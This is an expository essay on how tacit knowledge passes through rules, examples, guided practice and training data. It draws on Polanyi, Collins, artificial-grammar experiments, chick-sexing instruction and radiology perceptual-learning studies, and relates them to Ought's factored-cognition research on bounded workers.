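# Demonstrations, worked examples and apprenticeship as ways of passing on tacit knowledge

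## Tacit knowledge and the ways it can be passed on

Tacit knowledge is what people use to do or judge something reliably but cannot fully put into words. Cyclists keep their balance, doctors recognise a rash, and editors notice that a sentence sounds wrong, but few of them could explain how. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. Sociologists, psychologists and teachers have since applied the idea to the practical problem of how beginners can learn a skill that experts cannot fully explain. The traditional methods are demonstrations (performances of the task, or inputs paired with their correct outputs), worked examples (problems with every step of their solution shown) and apprenticeship (real work beside an expert who demonstrates, corrects and gradually steps back).

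The same problem has come up in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. One proposal is to have many workers jointly do what an expert does alone, with each worker spending a few minutes on a small piece of the task. None of them has time for an apprenticeship, but perhaps examples sent in messages between workers could replace it. Much of the evidence on whether they could comes from fields outside AI.

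### What a translator can and cannot say

A translator can translate the German words *doch* and *mal* correctly without being able to give a rule that would let someone who knows no German do the same. Suppose she translates *Komm doch mal vorbei* as "Why don't you drop by some time?" She can explain that *Komm* is the imperative of "come", that it belongs with *vorbei*, and that its form shows the speaker and listener are on familiar terms. *Doch* and *mal* are harder to explain. She may say that they soften a command into an invitation, which is right here but a poor guide elsewhere. In *Das ist doch klar* ("But that's obvious"), *doch* adds a touch of impatience, and as a one-word reply it contradicts a negative ("Yes, I did"). If pressed for a rule, she will probably give another example instead.

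Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Polanyi's better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from *The Tacit Dimension*. His main example is the cyclist, who can keep cycling even though he may have no idea how he stays upright, or a quite mistaken one.

Polanyi's explanation is that in any skilled act we attend to the whole and merely rely on the parts. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. If someone says "table" twenty times while attending to the lips and tongue, the word stops meaning anything. On this account we can use the parts only while attending to something else, so the expert is badly placed to report them. Polanyi found support in experiments by the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some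 of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked.

Polanyi argued that people can teach cycling or German without being able to tell all they know. Such teaching succeeds, he said, only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out instructions that do not define what he has to do. Even defining a word ultimately depends on pointing at instances and hoping that the other person sees what they have in common. A learner who sees it has discovered something that the teacher did not manage to say.

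Polanyi's claim is weaker than its slogan. He accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that this can help in training. He added that such studies are always incomplete, because a person who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of coordinating them. He asserted that "always" more than he demonstrated it, though one of his examples gives it some support. The British police of his day built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, but the resulting picture served only as one clue among others, while any acquaintance of the suspect could make the identification at a glance.

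### Which of it could be written down

Whether anyone could write a skill down depends on why nobody has done so. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how scientists learn from one another, found Polanyi's single term too coarse for that question. His 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but happens not to be. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins says the usual causes are that somebody is keeping a secret or that the expert does not realise what the novice needs to hear. For example, a translation agency might have a client who hates contractions. Everyone in the office knows this, but nobody thinks to tell the new recruit, even though one sentence would be enough. Much of what the laser builders in Collins's first study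 had to learn in person was of this sort.

Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Among translators, the closest example is perhaps an interpreter's ability to listen to one sentence while speaking the last. Collins holds that science could in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit. He also counts building a machine that performs a skill as making it explicit, so a somatic skill could become explicit in his sense without becoming any easier for a beginner to learn from written instructions.

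The last kind, collective tacit knowledge, comes from living in a society. The rules of language are the standard example. Collins's own example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the work, but they can't judge how far a finished loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. The translator needs this kind of knowledge to tell whether "drop by" will strike an English reader as warm or presumptuous. Collins thinks nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee". He sees no series of small steps from present knowledge to a written account of the social, though he allows that some genius may find one tomorrow.

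A single craft can draw on all three kinds of tacit knowledge. When one reviewer offered the master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, Collins objected that the three usually occur together. They also feel alike to the learner, because each seems to require spending time with someone who has it. So the failure of written instructions proves little by itself. The missing knowledge may be impossible to put into words, or the writer may have left out something that could have been written down, such as a client's dislike of contractions.

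### Four channels

A channel is any route by which an ability passes from one person or system to another. The four most important channels differ in what the sender provides and what the learner must supply.

The sender can state general rules, such as "in an invitation, the German word *doch* softens the command". Rules are easy to copy and check, but the learner has to understand the terms, notice when a rule applies and cope with the exceptions. Polanyi remarked that a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learnt to apply it at the bedside.

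An expert can teach by example without being able to explain the examples. A translator can give a learner twenty sentences containing the German word *doch*, each with its English version, without knowing why any of the translations is right. The learner must then work out which features of the sentences matter. Miton and DeDeo (2022), in *The Cultural Transmission of Tacit Knowledge*, point out that knowing which features matter is itself part of an expert's tacit knowledge. A novice cannot learn the violin by watching an orchestra, because she cannot tell what is essential from what is incidental. They add that some parts of a skill are used so rarely that a diligent observer may never see them. A worked example leaves the learner less to guess because it includes the steps, but it can include only those the expert is able to report.

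In guided practice, information passes in both directions. The learner tries, and the expert watches and responds to the mistake that learner has just made. The response may be very simple, as in Miton and DeDeo's examples of a shout of "back straight!" and a fishing instructor who ties a beginner's wrist to the rod. The learner supplies everything the teacher does not address.

They built a computer model to explain how so little could be enough. It represents a skill as thirty either-or choices, such as whether a rider raises or lowers her hands and straightens or relaxes her back. Some pairs of choices go well together and others clash, and a learner feels a clash as extra effort or clumsiness. The simulated learner drifts towards combinations with fewer clashes, and a single parameter, β, sets how sensitive she is to them. The teacher holds four of the thirty choices at their correct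 settings, and the learner settles the rest by feel. In about 70% of runs she ended with all thirty correct. Simulated imitators with the same average accuracy, who copied the practice with scattered errors, got all thirty right in 0.1% of runs. The taught learners' failures were worse, however. About a fifth of them finished more than fifteen choices away from the teacher, settled in bad habits that reinforced one another.

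This result involved no human participants, and it assumes that the correct practice is a reasonably comfortable solution, so that feedback from the task itself leads a nearly correct learner the rest of the way. A cyclist gets that feedback by wobbling. A translator who misreads *doch* gets none, because her wrong English sentence may be good English. She needs feedback from someone who knows German, and four well-chosen corrections may not take her as far.

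*Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship* (Matuschak) notes that fields such as research and design have strong traditions of mentorship, and that people struggle to learn them without it. This is a fair observation about how people learn these fields, but it does not establish that no other way would work.

Training on data is the newest channel. The sender supplies a large body of recorded inputs and outputs, which need not have been chosen to help a learner. The learner is typically a neural network, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. Engineers who could not state the rule for *doch* have built good translation systems this way. They can copy the weights exactly and with almost no effort, but they cannot read the rule off them. This is slightly awkward for Collins, since a machine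 now does something that looks like his collective kind, and still nobody has explained it. A language model can also use a handful of examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it belongs with the example channel.

### Workers who last minutes

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research organisation Ought, begins with a thought experiment about which questions you could answer in fifteen minutes with a computer. You could answer many, but probably not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics, because fifteen minutes is too short to learn the subject. In the thought experiment, you can then delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Every copy has 100 copies of its own, which makes 10,000 at the second level and a million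 at the third. The question is whether you could answer the physics question with their help.

Factored cognition means solving hard tasks by splitting them into small pieces for workers who do not see the whole. Each bounded worker is a person or one running instance of a model, with a fixed limit on time, reading or memory. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who presented the project for Ought in May 2018, explained that a worker receives a question in an isolated workspace and can make notes there, reply, or send sub-questions to other workers. Only messages pass between workspaces. A message may contain pointers, which are short references to stored material, so a worker can ask why the hero of a novel crashed his car without pasting in the novel.

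The isolation is deliberate, because Ought wanted thinking broken into explicit steps that people could inspect and a machine could learn to imitate, with no hidden understanding building up in anyone's head. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) proposed training systems on human demonstrations of how to split a task into simpler ones, but had tested this only on toy algorithmic problems. Another motive is security. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, who devised the scheme, hoped that a group could answer a query of complexity *k* by breaking it into pieces less complex than *k*, and repeat this until it reached basic queries of complexity *k*⁰ that nobody could simplify further. If the simplest message that could corrupt a worker is more complex than *k*⁰, no worker needs to read anything dangerous.

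Tacit knowledge makes the plan doubtful. Our translator uses her feel for *doch* when she reads a whole sentence, and workers who each see only a word or two may have no way to use it. Ought itself identified a closely related difficulty with problems that draw on concepts people learn over a long time. A reader who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved dozens of easier ones and formed habits of thought along the way. Workers who each have only fifteen minutes would have to replace those habits with something written. "It's not entirely clear to me how to do that," Stuhlmüller said.

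Ought's early trials suggest that splitting questions is itself a skill people learn through practice, even though the project was about doing without accumulated experience. In seven one-hour online sessions, groups of seven to ten people mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. Ought (2018) reported that questions which take one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. It came to favour limits on reading and writing, such as 400 characters, over limits on time. It also concluded that it wanted a mostly stable group of participants who could become expert at splitting questions. Ought called these trials exploratory and declined to draw firm conclusions from them.

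Bounded workers do, however, start with some skills. If each of them reads German, the group can read German, even if none of them can explain how they do it. The difficulty arises when no worker has the skill at the outset, or when the limits stop a worker from using it. Ought gave the example of judging whether two sentences contradict each other, which people can do easily unless the sentences are in a language that none of them knows.

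### Three questions to keep apart

Comparing apprentices with people who have only read the manual is less conclusive than it seems, because apprentices have had examples, a large number of them, and someone to correct their mistakes. Each of these three takes a different amount of time and effort, which matters for workers with limited time and attention.

If examples cannot teach what rules do not, or if most of the missing knowledge is relational, then the remedy is better instructions, which can be conveyed well in messages.

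The number of examples needed limits how they can be passed on. Five pairs of sentences fit into a message, but five thousand are too many to read in fifteen minutes. Pointers to the material help only partly, because a worker can pass on a pointer without opening it but learns nothing from the material until he does. A network needs to be trained on the five thousand pairs only once, whereas each new worker has to read them all again.

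If the learner also needs correction, someone who has the skill must see the attempt, and the learner must still be there to try again. A worker whose time has ended cannot try again and leaves behind only what he wrote. His successors could read his failed attempt and its correction as one more example, but only experiments can settle whether reading about another person's mistake can substitute for making it.

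## Learning hidden structure from examples in artificial grammar experiments

Psychologists test whether examples alone can teach a pattern by inventing one that nobody could already know. Participants study strings of letters that follow the pattern, without being told the rules, and then judge which new strings also follow it. Arthur Reber published the first study of this kind in 1967 and called what he observed implicit learning, meaning that people pick up the structure of something without realising it.

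### How an artificial grammar works

The pattern is usually a finite-state grammar, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each move adds a letter to the string. A small grammar needs only four states:

- State 1 (the start): write M and go to state 2, or write V and go to state 3.
- State 2: write T and stay, or write V and go to state 4.
- State 3: write X and stop.
- State 4: stop, or write R and go to state 3.

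MTTV starts with M, has T twice at state 2, then adds V and stops at state 4. MTTVRX continues from state 4 with R and ends with X at state 3. VRX is illegal because an opening V leads to state 3, where only X is available. But the pairs VR and RX both occur in MTTVRX, so someone who had learned only which letters can be adjacent would accept VRX.

Paul Reber, Laura Batterink and colleagues explain in *Implicit Learning* that the 1967 study was meant as a laboratory analogue of learning a language. According to the summary in *Influence of Emotions on Elementary-School Children's Implicit Learning*, participants memorised strings of consonants without knowing that the strings followed rules. Afterwards they memorised new strings more easily if those strings followed the same rules. They could also tell which strings followed the rules and which broke them, though they could not state the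 rules.

Later experiments found a reliable but small effect. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, gave 59 first-year psychology students in Paris 20 legal strings to study for ten minutes. Their grammar used the same five letters as the one above but allowed more routes. In both grammars, MTTV and MTTVRX are legal and VRX is not. The students then judged 50 strings twice each. Half the strings were legal, so guessing would give 50% correct. The 30 students whose instructions steered them away from looking for rules scored 63.3%, and the 29 who were looking for rules scored 60.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

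Older people do about as well. In *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, Knowlton and Squire (1996) showed 23 legal strings twice to 18 adults, average age 64, who copied each string from memory. The adults then accepted 63.5% of new legal strings and 41.5% of illegal ones, so 61% of their judgements were correct.

These scores may slightly overstate what people learned from the examples. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984) found that people who had never studied a legal string still scored significantly above 50% on their test, presumably because some illegal strings look odd. Accuracy this close to chance would be inadequate for a professional translator, but translators train for far longer than ten minutes.

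### Evidence for abstract rules

Reber concluded that people had absorbed the grammar itself, as an abstract structure they could use but not describe. An experiment he and Lewis published in 1977 seemed to support him. People studied legal strings and then rearranged scrambled letters into strings they thought were legal. If they were copying what they had seen, their solutions should have favoured the letter pairs that were common in the studied strings. But how often each pair appeared in their solutions had a correlation of only 0.04 with its frequency in the studied strings, compared with 0.72 for its frequency in all the strings the grammar can produce.

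Perruchet and Pacteau instead attributed the result to how the puzzles were made. Reber and Lewis had scrambled the legal strings that people had not studied, so letters that were scarce in the studied strings were plentiful in the puzzles. This pushed people towards the letter pairs they had seen too little of. *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge* tested this explanation on people who had studied only a list of letter pairs, from which nobody could work out the overall structure, and found the same pattern of correlations.

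Reber's view gets better support from experiments that change the letters between study and test. If B, F, K, L and N replace M, T, V, R and X, MTTVRX becomes BFFKLN, which shares no letters, and therefore no letter pairs, with the strings the learner studied. Knowlton and Squire describe two earlier studies in which people still classified such strings successfully. Mathews and colleagues (1989) gave participants several hundred training trials, but Gomez and Schvaneveldt (1994) found the same effect with much less training. Knowlton and Squire then found it too, though people did better when the letters stayed the same.

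So people learn something that is not tied to particular letters, but this abstraction may be far simpler than the grammar's set of states and moves. For example, a learner who has noticed that the second letter is often doubled will prefer BFFKLN to a string with no doubled letters, and will be right more often than by chance.

### Comparison with remembered strings

Lee Brooks proposed that people remember some of the strings they studied and accept a new one if it resembles one of those, without needing to abstract anything. A translator may work the same way when a new sentence reminds her of one she has already translated.

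To test this, Vokey and Brooks composed legal and illegal strings, some of each resembling a studied string and some not. Both legality and resemblance affected people's judgements. But Knowlton and Squire pointed out in 1994 that strings resembling a studied one also tend to contain more of the letter groups that are common across the whole study set. When they composed test strings without that difference, the effect of resemblance disappeared.

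In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992) compared 13 amnesic patients with 14 people whose memory was normal. The patients sorted new strings just as well, but they were worse at recognising the strings they had studied and at sorting when told to compare each new string with the old ones. If people ordinarily sorted strings by consciously recalling earlier examples, the patients should have done worse without those instructions too. The result does not rule out that stored examples influence judgement without being recalled.

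This evidence does not rule out a role for whole examples. Perruchet and Pacteau accept that comparison with remembered strings can explain performance when learners study a small number of strings repeatedly. But most of the experiments gave people about twenty strings and a few minutes, which is hardly enough time to memorise them well.

### Familiar pairs and triplets

Perruchet and Pacteau thought that people mostly learned which letters can stand next to each other. They gave another 30 students only a list of 51 letter pairs, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred in the 20 strings. This group scored 57.2%, a little below the students who had seen the strings. However, some of the test strings were illegal because of their first letter, which a list of pairs doesn't show. With those strings excluded, the pairs group scored 61.0% and the others 59.3%, which is not a reliable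 difference. On this test, the students who saw whole strings showed no measurable learning beyond the pairs and the permitted first letters.

A second experiment made the test harder by including strings like VRX, in which every pair is legal but one is in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau scored each student by subtracting the percentage of legal strings rejected from the percentage of illegal strings rejected, so that guessing gives zero. Students who had studied legal strings scored 19.6 on strings with an illegal pair and only 7.0 on strings with a misplaced one. Students who had studied random strings scored about zero on both. Those who had studied legal strings therefore knew a little about position, and it seems they mostly knew how strings begin. They scored 14.0 when the misplaced pair came first and 5.5 when it came later, but Perruchet and Pacteau made this comparison after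 the fact and treated it as only suggestive.

In another well-known experiment, Lewicki, Hill and Bizot (1988) had people respond to a target that moved around a screen according to complicated rules. People became faster where the target's position was predictable, yet could not state any of the rules. Perruchet, Gallego and Savy re-examined the task and found that the rules produced a simple pattern in which the target tended to visit every possible position before returning to one. People had learned this pattern and could use it deliberately when asked to predict the next position.

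Knowlton and Squire tried to separate the effect of rules from that of familiar fragments. They called the pairs and triplets in a string its chunks, a term psychologists use for familiar patterns that people take in as single units. A string's chunk strength was the average number of times its chunks had appeared during study. Legal and illegal test strings had almost the same average, 7.2 and 7.0, so people judging by average familiarity alone should have accepted both kinds equally often. Participants instead accepted 63.5% of the legal strings and 41.5% of the illegal ones, as already mentioned. Chunk strength also had a separate effect on their judgments.

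This is good evidence that people don't simply average the familiarity of the parts. It is weaker evidence that they learn abstract rules, because a string with one pair the learner has never seen, surrounded by very common ones, can have the same average chunk strength as a legal string made of moderately common pairs. A learner who rejects any string with an unfamiliar pair would then do better than chance without knowing any grammar. Knowlton and Squire themselves note that some rules are quite concrete, such as one about which letter may come first.

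Finite-state grammars may be a poor tool for testing whether people learn rules or chunks. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* points out that the permitted chunks capture most of the structure in such a grammar, so a learner who knows the chunks behaves much like one who knows the rules. It concludes that both sides have produced credible demonstrations. After ten minutes' exposure, knowledge of chunks probably explains most of a learner's score, but transfer to new letters shows that it does not explain all of it.

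### Whether people know what they have learned

Reber took people's failure to state the rules as a sign that their knowledge was unconscious. But if they had learned pairs of letters, they had no grammar to state. Dulany and his colleagues gave people the easier task of underlining the part of each string that made it legal, or crossing out the part that made it illegal. From these marks they could predict how each person had sorted the strings, with no significant variation left unexplained. They concluded that people had consciously learned many small, imperfect rules.

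The marks do not show exactly what those rules were. Someone who crosses out the T in a string such as MVRTR might believe that T cannot follow R, that R cannot follow T, or that T does not belong in fourth place. Perruchet and Pacteau therefore had 58 students study the usual 20 strings and then rate all 25 possible pairs of the five letters from 1 (certainly not seen) to 6 (certainly seen). Pairs that had appeared averaged 4.4 and the others 3.3. The researchers then calculated how each student would have sorted strings by rejecting any that contained an unrecognised pair. On the ordinary test, the calculated score was 18.9, against 17.2 for the students who actually took it.

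Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, likewise found that people's judgments of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how well they classified whole strings.

The close match has weaknesses. Perruchet and Pacteau adjusted the cut-off for "unrecognised" when a student would otherwise have rejected too few strings, and different groups of students rated the pairs and sorted the strings. Perruchet and Pacteau also conceded that a person may recognise a pair just because it is easy to read, without remembering it.

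Another study of amnesia poses a harder problem for the view that people judge strings by consciously remembering chunks. The 11 patients in Knowlton and Squire's 1996 study could recall nothing of a short story after a delay, yet they accepted 62.5% of legal strings and 43.8% of illegal ones, close to the figures for people with normal memory. In a further experiment, their conscious memory for chunks was impaired. If their judgements depended on that memory, they should have sorted the strings less accurately than people with normal memory. With so few patients, and scores so near to chance in both groups, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, it suggests that healthy people may not base their judgements on the pairs they can report.

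Later researchers also asked people how confident they were. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which participants were right 65% of the time when they said they were literally guessing. The sample was small, ten people judging by the statistics, and their scores varied widely. The participants had knowledge but did not know that they had it, which is compatible with recognising a pair when shown one. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as unconscious. Paul Reber (2013) warns that defining implicit learning as learning outside awareness requires a precise definition of consciousness, and that different memory systems learn in parallel, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

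### What could go into a message

Someone who wants to pass the skill on can leave consciousness undefined, as long as they can elicit the knowledge from the person who has it. Fragments are easy to elicit. The list in Perruchet and Pacteau's first experiment contained just 14 different letter pairs. Anyone who checked the 50 test strings against those pairs, and against the rule that a string must begin with M or V, would sort 49 of them correctly. They would get only VRRRM wrong, because all its pairs are legal but VR cannot come first. The students who had learned from examples sorted about 60% correctly.

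The students also didn't have to be able to write out the list of legal pairs. When Perruchet and Pacteau averaged the ratings of their 58 students, 11 of the 14 legal pairs were rated higher than every illegal pair. The other three were the ones that had appeared least often. Someone could have recovered most of the list by showing the students each pair and asking whether it looked familiar, even though the students had no idea what rule they were following.

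That works because five letters make only 25 pairs, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words makes 100 million. A translator's feel for *doch* also depends on more than the word next to it. The questioner has to suspect that pairs are what matter, too. Someone using the notes on Perruchet and Pacteau's second test would wrongly accept all 24 strings with a misplaced pair, and the notes would be useless if the letters changed.

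Notes of this kind cannot capture a judgement of similarity. The next worker needs the examples themselves, and must decide what counts as a resemblance. In these experiments the examples would be easy to send, since the 20 strings total 102 letters and Ought's limit for a worker was around 400 characters. An expert who compares a new case with thousands of old ones could not send them so easily. Whole strings keep the order and repetitions that a list of pairs loses, so a sender who does not know which features of the examples matter does better to send them whole as long as they fit.

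## Learning to see from labelled cases in chick sexing and radiology

The students in the grammar experiments saw only legal strings while they studied, and nobody corrected them. People who judge by eye for a living usually learn instead by looking at a case, saying what it is, and finding out whether they were right. Hatchery workers learn to tell male chicks from female ones this way, and psychologists have tried the same method on novices learning to read X-rays. The answer after each guess may be a single word, such as "male" or "fracture".

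### How a label teaches

Even a one-word answer can shift a learner's attention towards the features that predict that answer. A trainee chick sexer looking at the bead, a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent of a day-old chick, may assume that a large bead means a male. Size is a fair clue, but shape is a better one, because male beads bulge outwards and female beads are usually flat or hollow.

Her judgement can be written as a weighted sum. Say she scores each bead +1 or −1 for size (large or small) and +1 or −1 for shape (bulging or not), and starts with weights of 0.6 on size and 0.1 on shape. A large, hollow bead scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Because the total is positive, she says "male", but her instructor corrects her to "female". If each mistake moves both weights by 0.2 in the direction that would have helped, the weights become 0.4 and 0.3, and the same bead scores 0.1. She therefore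 gets the next such bird wrong too. The weights then move to 0.2 and 0.5, and she gets birds like this right from then on.

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, describe visual learning roughly as later stages of the brain learning how heavily to weigh signals from earlier ones. This account doesn't require the trainee to be able to say what has changed.

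Some evidence suggests that such training alters how things look to the learner. Jacoby and Kellman (2026), in *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, trained 31 psychology students on magnified photographs of ten kinds of skin lesion, including warts, harmless moles and two forms of melanoma. In each of 500 trials, a student saw two photographs, clicked on the one that matched a given name, and then saw a tick or a cross and the correct name of each lesion. The students named 17% of new photographs correctly before training, where guessing would give 10%, and 73% afterwards. They also rated pairs of photographs for similarity on a scale from 1 to 9. Ratings for two lesions of the same kind rose from 5.57 to 6.23, and those for lesions of different kinds fell from 4.24 to 3.97.

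A student who silently recognised two warts might rate them as alike because both were warts. Jacoby and Kellman tested one version of this possibility and found that kinds with overlapping names, such as basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, did not come to seem more alike than other pairs. This result counts against an influence from shared words, but less clearly against silent recognition. The study had no untrained comparison group, and it left out three students who had improved by less than 30 points. Their omission matters little, because even if they had gained nothing, the average gain would have been about 51 points instead of 55.

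### A page of instructions for sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but the visible differences between the sexes appear only about a month after hatching. People kept poultry for thousands of years before anyone found a usable difference in newly hatched chicks, in Japan in the 1920s. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

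Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional chick sexers who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years. The sexers reported a top speed of about 960 birds an hour, with 99.4% accuracy. On average they had needed 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and some needed several more years to master the rarest types. They had learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked, and none remembered being shown a simple diagram.

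Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studied how people recognise objects, had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over photographs of male and female chicks' vents in a well-known textbook without finding the difference. Other psychologists he asked had failed too. The correctly sorted examples were not enough, because the psychologists did not know which part of each picture to look at.

The researchers then found Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched and questioned him while he sexed several hundred more, and asked him to circle the important area on each of the 18 photographs. When they compared the circled areas, they noticed that the male beads were convex and the female ones flat or concave. Some of the professionals had already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". The researchers sketched the contrast and showed it to Carlson,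 who agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

The instructions fit on a single sheet. Readers were to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of each picture, then look for a bead between the ends of the lobes or slightly above. A male bead would look round and full, like a ball or a watermelon. A female one would look either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Small drawings illustrated each shape, and reading the sheet took about a minute.

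To test it, Biederman and Shiffrar asked 36 students and staff at two universities to sort the 18 photographs, nine of each sex, without feedback. They got 60.5% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who then read the sheet and sorted the pictures again in a new order scored 84%. The five professionals scored 72% on the same photographs. A second attempt alone did not help, since 16 people who had no instructions went from 59.0% to 54.1%. (The article describes the uninstructed group as half of the 36 but gives results for 16.)

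The novices also came to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. So the novices seem to have learned from the sheet much of what the professionals used to judge these pictures.

In Collins's terms, much of this skill was relational, because it could be put into words but nobody had done so for beginners. Writing it down took both Carlson, who knew where to look, and the researchers, who worked out how to describe what was there.

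### What the photographs left out

Biederman and Shiffrar took their rule from the same 18 photographs they used for the test, and nobody tried it on a fresh set, where it might have worked less well. The original photographer had also chosen the pictures to show rare and difficult types. When the researchers weighted the scores by how often each type occurs in ordinary flocks, the instructed novices scored 89.8% and the professionals 84.1%.

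Both figures for the professionals are far below their accuracy at work, so the comparison understates what they know. The main reason for the gap is that sexing a photograph is a different task. With a live chick, a sexer can press and release the vent and watch the bead change shape. In one photograph, the camera angle made a hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals got it wrong. None of them had worked from pictures before, and most had reservations about doing so.

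The novices could also take as long as they liked, whereas Carlson looked at each bead for about half a second. He first had to open the vent with his fingers, which could injure the bird if he was slow or clumsy. The sheet did not teach this handling, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals in a hatchery straight away.

Sexers also had to be very accurate. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right about 97% of the time to break even. At 90%, a sexer would have lost more than two cents a bird.

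The last few percentage points of accuracy seem to depend on examples. The professionals said they matched birds to "types", and one reported learning 45 for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that the professionals use this matching for the uncommon birds in which the shape of the bead is hard to see. They suggested that an album of rare types could save beginners years of waiting to come across such birds, but they did not make one.

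### When a rule is enough

A recent controlled trial in radiology also found that written instructions could work as well as practice. In *Improving membranous urethral length measurements on prostate MRI*, Goedegebuure, Boellaard and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of teaching doctors to measure a short section of the urethra on prostate scans. Its length helps predict whether a patient will regain bladder control after surgery. One group read an illustrated document, a second worked through 40 cases online with feedback on each, and a third did the same 40 cases in a six-hour online class with experts.

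The 81 doctors who finished measured the same 20 test scans before and after training. Their average distance from the experts' measurement fell from 3.32 to 2.23 mm with the document, from 3.34 to 2.13 mm with the online cases and from 3.33 to 2.18 mm in the class. The groups' gains did not differ significantly. Most of these doctors already read prostate scans, so they needed only an agreed place to start and stop measuring. Goedegebuure and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of the task. The study had no untrained group, so part of the improvement could have come from measuring the same scans twice.

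Rules seem to do worse with melanoma. Doctors commonly teach the ABCD rule, which is to look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter above six millimetres. *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, a review of training studies, cites experiments in which teaching novices such a rule had little effect on their accuracy, but showing them harmless and malignant lesions side by side enabled them to detect melanoma without any rule.

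The difference probably lies in the features. A bead either bulges or doesn't, and a bulging one looks that way from almost any angle. "Irregular" and "varied" are matters of degree, and harmless moles can be both. A beginner who has memorised the rule still needs examples to see how irregular a border has to be before it matters.

### Perceptual learning modules

Philip Kellman, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues have turned practice with labelled cases into a teaching method. It uses perceptual learning modules, which are computer programs that present many short classification problems and show the answer immediately after each one. Learners spend nearly all their time looking at cases and classifying them rather than reading explanations.

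*Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* describes a module for teaching students to recognise diseases in microscope images of tissue. Each image appears above five choices, four diseases and "normal". After every answer, the program recalculates which category the learner most needs to see, based on her accuracy, her speed and how long ago that category last appeared. At least three other images must come between two images of the same category, so she can't just repeat her last answer. Once she has identified a category correctly three times in a row, each time within a time limit, the program stops showing it and gives the remaining time to the others.

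The training requires speed because it aims at quick recognition, and a slow correct answer may come from reasoning through a list of features. Retiring categories means two learners may see very different numbers of images before they finish.

Chen and colleagues summarise an early trial of such a module, in which Krasne and colleagues gave first- and second-year medical students 261 images of skin tissue. The students' accuracy rose by about 13% in a median of 15 minutes. In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* (Salava and Salmela, 2022), 39 students in a Finnish dermatology course completed modules at the beginning, middle and end of the course. They became more accurate, faster and more confident, but because they were also attending the course, the improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the modules.

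### Novices against radiologists

Studies that compare novices with specialists give better evidence of how far labelled cases can take a beginner. Chen and colleagues ran six experiments in which people with no medical training judged whether X-rays of hips showed a fracture, as half of them did. After a mistake, the novice saw the same image again with arrows marking any fracture, so the feedback showed where to look as well as labelling the case.

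In the first two experiments in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023), novices scored 55.9% before training. Different groups then practised on between 200 and 1,280 images and took a test on new ones. Even after 1,280 images, the average novice scored slightly below both the five trainee radiologists and the five qualified radiologists who took the test, at about 90% against 94%.

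The best five novices in the longest experiment overtook the specialists. Chen and colleagues estimated that novices this able would match qualified radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes of practice. They chose the five on one half of the test and scored them on the other half, so lucky guesses did not inflate the result. Still, the result covers only five of about two dozen novices and one kind of fracture. Radiologists must recognise many other things in the same image, including ones nobody has asked about.

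A worker limited to Ought's fifteen minutes would get through about 325 X-rays at the novices' average speed, well short of what even the best novices needed. But a sender might get by with supplying fewer images than the learner looks at, since novices who saw 320 X-rays twice did as well on new ones as novices who saw 640 different X-rays once.

This repetition may help only up to a point. Chen and colleagues expected people to learn faster from difficult images, as artificial neural networks often do, so they showed one group 62 hard images four times each. This group did worse than people who had seen 200 ordinary images once. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of the images, but the group had also seen far fewer different hips.

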